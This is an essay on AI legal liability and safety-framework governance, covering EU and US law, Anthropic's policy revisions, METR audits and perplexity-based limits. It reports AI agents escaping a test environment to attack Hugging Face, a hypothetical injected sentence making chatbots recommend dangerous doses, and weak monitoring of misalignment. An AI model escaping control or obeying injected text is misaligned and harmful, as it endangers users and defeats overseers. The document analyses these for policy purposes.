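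The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, but the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products supplied before December 9, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union corrected the date in May 2026.

It is harder to tell which rules apply to a chatbot launched in 2025 and updated in 2027. The Directive restarts its ten-year limit on claims when a product returns to the market after a substantial modification. This suggests that a big enough update could bring an old product under the new rules, though a routine patch probably would not.

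A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". A court considers when the maker placed the product on the market or, if the maker kept control of it afterwards, when it left the maker's control. A maker still has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it doesn't supply them. A chatbot that runs on the maker's own servers may never leave the maker's control, in which case a court would presumably judge it as it stood on the day of the harm.

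The articles do not explain how a maker's control of a product ends. If a maker shuts down its update server in 2030, it may argue that the product left its control that day, and an injured user may reply that the maker could have kept the server running. If courts accepted the maker's argument, makers would have a reason to end support early. Liability is also harder to settle when customers pin versions. If a hospital refuses an update and a patient is hurt, the maker can argue that it supplied the necessary fix. But if the court finds the product defective, the hospital's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

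### Presumptions and defences

A court must presume that a product is defective if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so failing to follow one does not trigger the presumption. If a law made compliance with a live list compulsory, failing to comply could trigger it, and each new entry would make some claims easier to prove.

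The court also presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A maker therefore has good reason to keep old models and rulebooks for much longer than the 12 months that the payment card standard requires for logs. The courts will have to decide whether a maker "fails to disclose" a model that it deleted years earlier.

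A maker has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. For software within the maker's control, this defence does not apply if the defect is due to an update, or to the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety".

A maker has another defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom the EU's Court of Justice held that only accessible knowledge counts. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European maker could hardly be expected to find. The defence would be much harder to use for an attack described on a popular English-language forum.

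The development risk defence may fail even for an attack that nobody has described. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused it to a drinks company whose mineral water bottle had exploded in a child's hands. The company could not have found the hairline crack in that bottle, but everyone in the trade knew that bottles could have such cracks. AI developers likewise know that users can trick chatbots, even if the developers don't know which words will work. A court could treat each new trick as an instance of that known risk, and refuse the defence, or as a new kind of defect, to which the defence might apply.

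Under the new Directive, the relevant knowledge is what was available when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Courts will probably count later discoveries against a maker that could still send updates, because reading the "or" as letting the maker choose the earlier date would leave the second half of the clause with little purpose. The rule on missing updates does not formally remove the state-of-knowledge defence, so a maker that sent no fix can still use it if the flaw remained undiscoverable until the harm occurred.

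The answer may also depend on the country. Governments may keep existing laws that deny makers this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg denied it altogether under the 1985 directive. Governments may also introduce new exceptions for particular kinds of product, if they can justify them in the public interest.

### The American standard of care

In American negligence law, the injured person must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Following an official standard or the custom of the trade is usually evidence of care, but not a full defence.

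In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast lost barges in a storm in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that had persuaded other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, writing that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

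In 1947 Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. No rulebook version appears in the formula, although a newly published warning can raise the estimate of P overnight.

Breaking a safety rule is more serious than departing from custom. In many states, breaching a statute or regulation counts as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident and the maker has no accepted excuse. Compliance helps the maker less than a breach hurts it, except where federal law overrides state law and can block the claim entirely. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law blocks many claims over medical devices with premarket approval.

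### Notice before punishment

A fine requires more warning than compensation does. Under the European Directive, a maker pays compensation because its product was unsafe, even if nobody had told the maker to change it. A fine punishes the maker for disobeying a rule, which is hard to justify if the maker had no chance to obey. The Supreme Court's decision for Fox and ABC concerned a policy the regulator adopted only after the broadcasts. A rule published at nine in the morning and enforced at noon raises a similar objection, because few companies could read it, change their product and test the change in three hours.

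American federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. They can shorten the wait for good cause, and aviation regulators do so when they find a dangerous fault. An emergency airworthiness directive can take effect as soon as the aircraft's owner receives it and forbid further flights until a mechanic has inspected the plane. This is fair because the regulator contacts the owner directly and the owner can comply immediately by not flying. An order to switch off one function of a chatbot could also take effect on receipt, but an order to retrain the model would have to allow time for the work.

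In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of forbidden items was in an annex that the EU had kept secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because they had no way to read it. A regulator might want to keep a list of attacks on AI systems secret for security reasons, but that list would face the same objection unless the regulator gave it to every company that had to follow it.

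### Harm on day 9

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States in 2027. On day 0, an agency adds a new attack to its list of attacks that chatbots must block. The attack is a hidden sentence that makes chatbots recommend dangerous doses of medicine. Makers have until day 14 to block it. On day 9, a user pastes in a web page that contains the sentence, follows the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. The company releases a patch on day 12.

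The company never broke the rule, so a regulator could not fairly fine it for a violation. The user may still be owed compensation.

In the EU, the user probably could not rely on the presumption of defect, because the requirement was not yet mandatory on day 9. The user would still have a strong case, because the attack had been public for nine days, which rules out the state-of-knowledge defence, and the company controlled the software. The company's best argument is that the agency had judged 14 days reasonable, so nobody was entitled to expect a fix by day 9. A court might accept this, but the agency may have chosen 14 days to give makers enough time, without judging the chatbot safe in the meantime.

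The patch does not prove the user's case either. A product is not defective merely because a better version comes out later. However, a court can consider a maker's safety interventions, and might treat an urgent patch as one.

In the United States, a jury would consider what a careful company would have done in those nine days. If a patch needed 12 days of work, the company might still have warned users or blocked pasted pages. Suppose blocking pasted pages until the patch was ready would have cost $60,000 in lost business, and a serious injury would cost $2 million. Hand's formula favours blocking if the chance of such an injury before the patch was 5%, because the expected loss would be $100,000, but not if the chance was 2%, because the expected loss would be $40,000. The parties would have to argue about the probability, since nobody would know it.

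The user's lawyer generally could not use the patch to prove negligence. Federal courts exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose, and most states have similar rules, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. If the company denied that a fix was possible, the lawyer could use the patch to show that it was. The user might also sue under American product liability law, which can make a seller liable without proof of negligence, but courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product.

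The likely position changes with the day of the harm:

| Day of harm | EU Directive | US negligence law | Fine for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days before publication, attack unknown | The company may have the state-of-knowledge defence | The user will probably lose | No |
| Day 9 | The user has a strong case but no presumption | A jury could decide either way | No |
| Day 20, if the company had not patched | The court presumes a defect | The breach may count as negligence in itself | Yes |

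### California's suit against OpenAI

Most AI developers have no settled rulebook of this kind, but a government can still plead a standard of care against them, as California did when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

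The complaint accuses OpenAI of developing models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". This standard has no version number, so the state builds its case from what it says OpenAI knew and promised:

- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, and it removed safeguards from them during experiments.
- It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.
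- It broke its own internal policies.
- It assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant watch.

The attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable", according to the complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the duty as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" in a statement quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026, Wall Street Journal).

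Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't help an engineer much in deciding which safeguards are proper. The claims about broken promises are easier to tie to a date, because a court can compare what OpenAI said on a given day with what it was doing then. Under these claims, a company that promises little faces less risk than one that promises a lot, unless the court also accepts the broader claim.

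OpenAI's reply appeals partly to custom. Its spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). There is some evidence of a common practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the evaluation group METR testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. This could help OpenAI in a negligence case, but a court could also conclude, as Hand did about tugs, that the whole industry was behind.

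The suit isn't a negligence case, though. California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be

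80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a tiny amount for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every user, and the court orders may matter more in any case.

Public Citizen and three other groups sued four days earlier on a different theory. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses five AI developers, including OpenAI, of knowing that "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". California's theory would allow a developer to test dangerous models with adequate safeguards. If no safeguard is adequate, a developer may be able to meet that standard only by stopping the tests.

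Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. American courts already treat blasting this way, so a company that sets off explosives pays for the damage however careful it was. If courts did the same for advanced AI, they would have much less need to establish which safety rules applied at the time. Developers would still have a reason to follow new rules, because fewer accidents would mean fewer payments, but complying would not excuse them from paying for the accidents that still happened.

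### When the published rule is wrong

A safety rule can be too weak. If the agency's list of attacks that products must block omits a well-known one, a maker that blocks everything on the list can still be liable in Europe, because its product must also be as safe as people are entitled to expect. In the United States, compliance would help the maker's defense but would not rule out liability.

A safety rule can also cause the harm. Suppose a new rule makes chatbots refuse any message that mentions a certain drug, and a parent whose child has swallowed that drug gets no advice. Under the European Directive, a maker is not liable if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This narrow defence should protect a maker that had no lawful alternative, but not one that chose to follow a voluntary standard. Following a private rulebook would not normally qualify either.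 A court can also forbid a company to follow such a rulebook, as the Utah court did when it stopped DigiCert from revoking a customer's certificates.

The parent may then have nobody to sue under the Directive, because rule publishers are not on its list of those who can be held liable. Governments may set up compensation schemes for such cases but don't have to. A publisher could count as the maker of a defective component if it supplied a file that chatbots loaded automatically, but a list that people merely read is unlikely to qualify. In a case decided by the Court of Justice in 2021, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

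American law offers a few more ways to sue private publishers of standards. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a body whose standards most of the country's blood banks followed. In 1984 the association had not recommended a test that would have screened out some donors at high risk of carrying HIV, and a patient caught the virus from a transfusion. Other courts have refused to hold standard-setters liable, often because those bodies could not force anyone to follow their advice. Injured people usually can't sue the federal government over the policy choices behind a safety rule.

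Some liability would encourage publishers to check their entries. But a small non-profit that maintains a daily list could not afford many lawsuits, and it might respond by adding entries late or wording them vaguely. It seems fairer to hold a publisher responsible for ignoring evidence than for every entry that turns out to be wrong. The New Jersey jury found that the blood banks' association had ignored evidence. A dated record of what a publisher knew and why it acted would help a court decide whether it had done the same.

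### Safe harbours tied to a dated version

A safe harbour is a law that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Connecticut's law gives them six months and protects them only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their actual losses.

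Such laws establish which day's rule applies and reward companies for keeping records, but they can also reward delay. Suppose the chatbot company could have rushed out its patch by day 3 for an extra $50,000, and that each day without the patch causes $10,000 of expected injuries. Rushing would avoid nine days of injuries, or $90,000, which is more than it would cost. But with a full safe harbour until day 14, rushing would not reduce the company's liability, so the company might reasonably wait.

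A better design would protect a company from liability only for dangers it did not know about, and withdraw that protection if it ignored a cheap temporary measure. This would bring back some of the disputes about reasonable care that the safe harbour was meant to avoid. A simpler option is to presume that a company took reasonable care if it complied with the dated version, but let an injured person rebut this by showing that the company knew about the danger and could easily have reduced it.

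An EU country could not adopt either design for claims under the Directive, which bars national laws from limiting the maker's liability to the injured person. European legislators would have to amend the Directive. American states have more freedom to experiment. A limit on punitive damages like Connecticut's is probably the safest place to start, because the company would still have to pay for the injuries it could have prevented between day 3 and day 12.

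## AI developers' safety frameworks and the laws on revising them

The most detailed safety rules for advanced AI come from the companies that build it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each capability requires. The developer judges its own models against the framework and can amend it at any time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on these frameworks.

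### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. The first four versions together lasted 29 months, and the next five came out within 134 days.

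| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three, with no fixed tests | New threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
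| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold models back | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold no longer open to its easiest-to-meet reading | Nothing |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic's trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons, hard to classify | Same change |
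| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to meet, and fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change to the company's safety framework, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Several changes came close to a model release. Version 2.0 came seven days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.2 came eight days before Claude Opus 4. Version 2.1 came 35 days after one release and 52 days before the next. Version 3.0 came a week after Claude Sonnet 4.6, version 3.1 came five days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.2 came 13 days after Claude Opus 4.7. A company that releases a model every month or two can hardly amend anything without being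 close to a release, so these gaps prove little on their own, and what each amendment changed matters more.

An auditor can easily find out which version of Anthropic's policy applied on a given day, because the policy's web page lists the old versions with their effective dates (Anthropic, 2026). The list also links to marked-up comparisons for some versions. The largest change, version 3.0, is the hardest to trace because the list has no marked-up comparison for it, and its changelog entry is two short sentences with a link to the announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

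The safety goals that version 3.0 introduced also have a dated archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal the company set in February 2026 to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal was due by January 1, 2027, and Anthropic recorded it as complete on October 6, 2026. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but the archive lets anyone check whether it moved a date.

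OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often. OpenAI published a trial version in December 2023 and a second version on April 15, 2025, one day before it released its o3 model. The second version stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announced this publicly. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, a day before releasing Gemini 2.0 widely. It revised the framework again that September, adding harmful manipulation, a risk very similar to the one OpenAI had stopped tracking in April.

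### Rules that loosen when they start to bind

In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. One was that version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

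The wording did change as Calvin describes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 still recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one of those competitors lacks strong safety measures.

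The timing also supports the charge. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that promise seven weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with the third level of safeguards. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

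Anthropic replies that its early commitments rested on poor knowledge. That is plainly true of some of them, and keeping those would have protected nobody. The first version of its policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times as much effective computing power became dangerous. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.

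Poor knowledge is a much weaker justification for dropping the promise to hold models back. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because careless developers will set the pace if careful ones pause. That worry was already familiar in 2023, and Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Admitting in advance that a promise might not hold is better than breaking it without warning, but the change still removed a constraint shortly before it might have mattered. Anthropic has since shown some restraint voluntarily, pausing the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause is harder to rely on than a promised one, because the company can end it whenever it chooses.

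### What the law requires of a revision

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

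A developer can change its framework without approval or advance notice, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. If a developer loosens a safeguard on June 1, releases a model under the looser rule on June 6 and publishes the change on June 30, it has met the deadline, even though customers used the model for 24 days without knowing the rule had changed. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point, since the company promises to publish each version on or before the date it takes effect.

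SB 53 may not apply to changes in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its frontier compliance framework, to meet the Californian requirements. One reason for the separate document is that the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, whereas Anthropic's policy is about threats on the scale of human extinction or global breakdown. Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, the promises that the state enforces are weaker than those in the policy that the public debates. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a broken promise in either document.

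The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law may be going out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

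The European Union relies on a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, the Code sets these rules on revising a framework:

- Each update must have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.
- The developer must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that it is not following it.
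- It must give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework, and each update, within five business days of confirming it.

In Europe, the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to deal with the risks. European officials see a change within about a week, including the confidential parts, while Californians see a redacted text within a month. A developer that follows both sets of rules has to explain its changes to a regulator and to the public. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, which gives them a reason to take its questions about a changelog seriously.

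As of early December 2026, New York had no such law in force, but its RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It will require developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### METR's October review

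Publishing a rule does not show whether the company follows it. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published an outside review of one part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing its comments.

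METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version could not have reached.

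The review did not test compliance with a particular version of the policy, but the version is easy to identify because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report, including the rule on coverage dates that version 3.4 introduced. Under that version, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument may rest heavily on the models' limitations while the risk is merely plausible. Anthropic could therefore satisfy its own standard in July with evidence that METR found inadequate for ruling out misalignment. As models improve, the same evidence will stop being enough, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

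An outsider could not repeat the audit. Anyone can download the rule, but outsiders cannot access all the models that were audited. The report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, including an unreleased one identified only as "Model 2". METR's reasoning is public, but most people can see the evidence only in redacted form. The review came out 97 days after the coverage date, when Anthropic was already selling newer models.

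Even METR has had trouble tying its reviews to a fixed text. In March 2026 METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage. In May METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of a section on automated research. In both cases it expected the final public version to resemble the changes it had seen, "though not necessarily in exact wording". If METR had recorded a hash of each text it read, a later auditor with access to Anthropic's files could confirm which version it had reviewed.

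Anthropic improved the terms on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It gave up its veto over their reports but can still require narrow redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

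### A threshold that moved during the measurement

That assessment concerned the most contested rule in the policy, the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate because AI is doing much of the research. Version 3.4 gives an example. Suppose progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, three times from more hardware and three times from better algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one:

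9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

The definition has changed twice since version 3.0, which referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 ruled out that reading. In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

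The second comparison can decide the result. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to a factor of three a year, and AI brings it back up to nine, the earlier record. AI has doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch runaway improvement, and a steady overall rate may simply continue. That aim is sensible, but the amendment made the threshold harder to meet and took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models.

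According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In the example above, that would mean about 76-fold progress a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that nobody can measure reliably.

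Within nine days in November, investors and the public received four statements about the threshold:

- **November 2.** In an amended prospectus for investors, Anthropic said that it might meet the threshold imminently. It added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).
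- **November 5.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
- **November 9.** Anthropic's safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
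- **November 10.** In a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic as a whole has crossed it but none of its models has, a reader can't tell whether the review is required. A determination based on expected progress gives earlier warning than one based on finished models, but the policy should specify what follows from it.

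### A federal test that outsiders cannot read

The US government also tests advanced models before release, under rules that outsiders cannot inspect. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

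In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose the framework's details. Without them, outsiders cannot audit decisions made under the framework, because they cannot determine what a model had to do to pass, whether the criteria changed between June and July, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same ones. A company that has seen the criteria could comply with them, unlike the passenger stopped at Vienna airport under a secret list, but it could not easily prove to a customer or court that it had.

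The government has a good reason to keep some material secret, because publishing a set of weapons questions would help attackers and companies that want to train for the test. That reason does not apply to the criteria for passing, the date each version took effect or the name of the official who decides. The government could also publish a hash of the secret questions, which would let a judge or inspector check later that the file had not changed, without revealing anything useful about the questions.

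### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Some developers now want common limits that would rise over time. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with a similar aim that month, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had already planned a policy framework on the pace of development for January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

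Limits of this kind need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

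A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The calculation takes little compute, and two laboratories with the same model and the same text will get the same number, which is not true of most safety tests.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected to using it as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without improving its prediction of ordinary text,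 so a company close to the limit would have reason to focus on it.

A simple trick shows how gaming could work. Take a model with a perplexity of 5 and a rule that forbids anything below 6. Before the test, the company makes the model give four fifths of its weight to its real prediction and spread the rest evenly over its whole vocabulary. With tens of thousands of tokens to share it, each gains almost nothing, so the probability of every correct token falls by about a fifth and perplexity rises to

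5 / 0.8 = 6.25.

The model now passes, but its first choice for the next token is unchanged, and the company can remove the blend after the test. An inspector with access to the model could catch this trick, but would find it harder to catch a company that had deliberately trained its model to predict the kind of text used in the test badly.

Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one measure among several. The companies would also have to use a fixed test text and replace it from time to time, because a model that has seen the text in training will score too well. Each replacement changes the scale, so a limit of 6 on the old text might correspond to 7 on the new one. The companies would need to test the same models on both texts to avoid accidentally loosening the limit.

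## Certifying AI systems that keep changing

Unlike a developer's own safety framework, which it can revise whenever its board agrees, the EU AI Act sets requirements that the developer cannot change. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the company providing it must show that the system meets these requirements. It must show this again after a substantial modification, so the law has to distinguish changes that require a new assessment from those that don't.

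### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

As in other EU product law, a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the AI Act's standards in April 2025, but Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, still described the standards and the supporting guidance as evolving in September 2026. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to fill the gap and promised to keep updating it. The guide lists the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary as currently applicable, although ISO replaced that edition in 2020.

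Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. A provider may therefore prefer to leave an old system unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

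Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider approves the plan.

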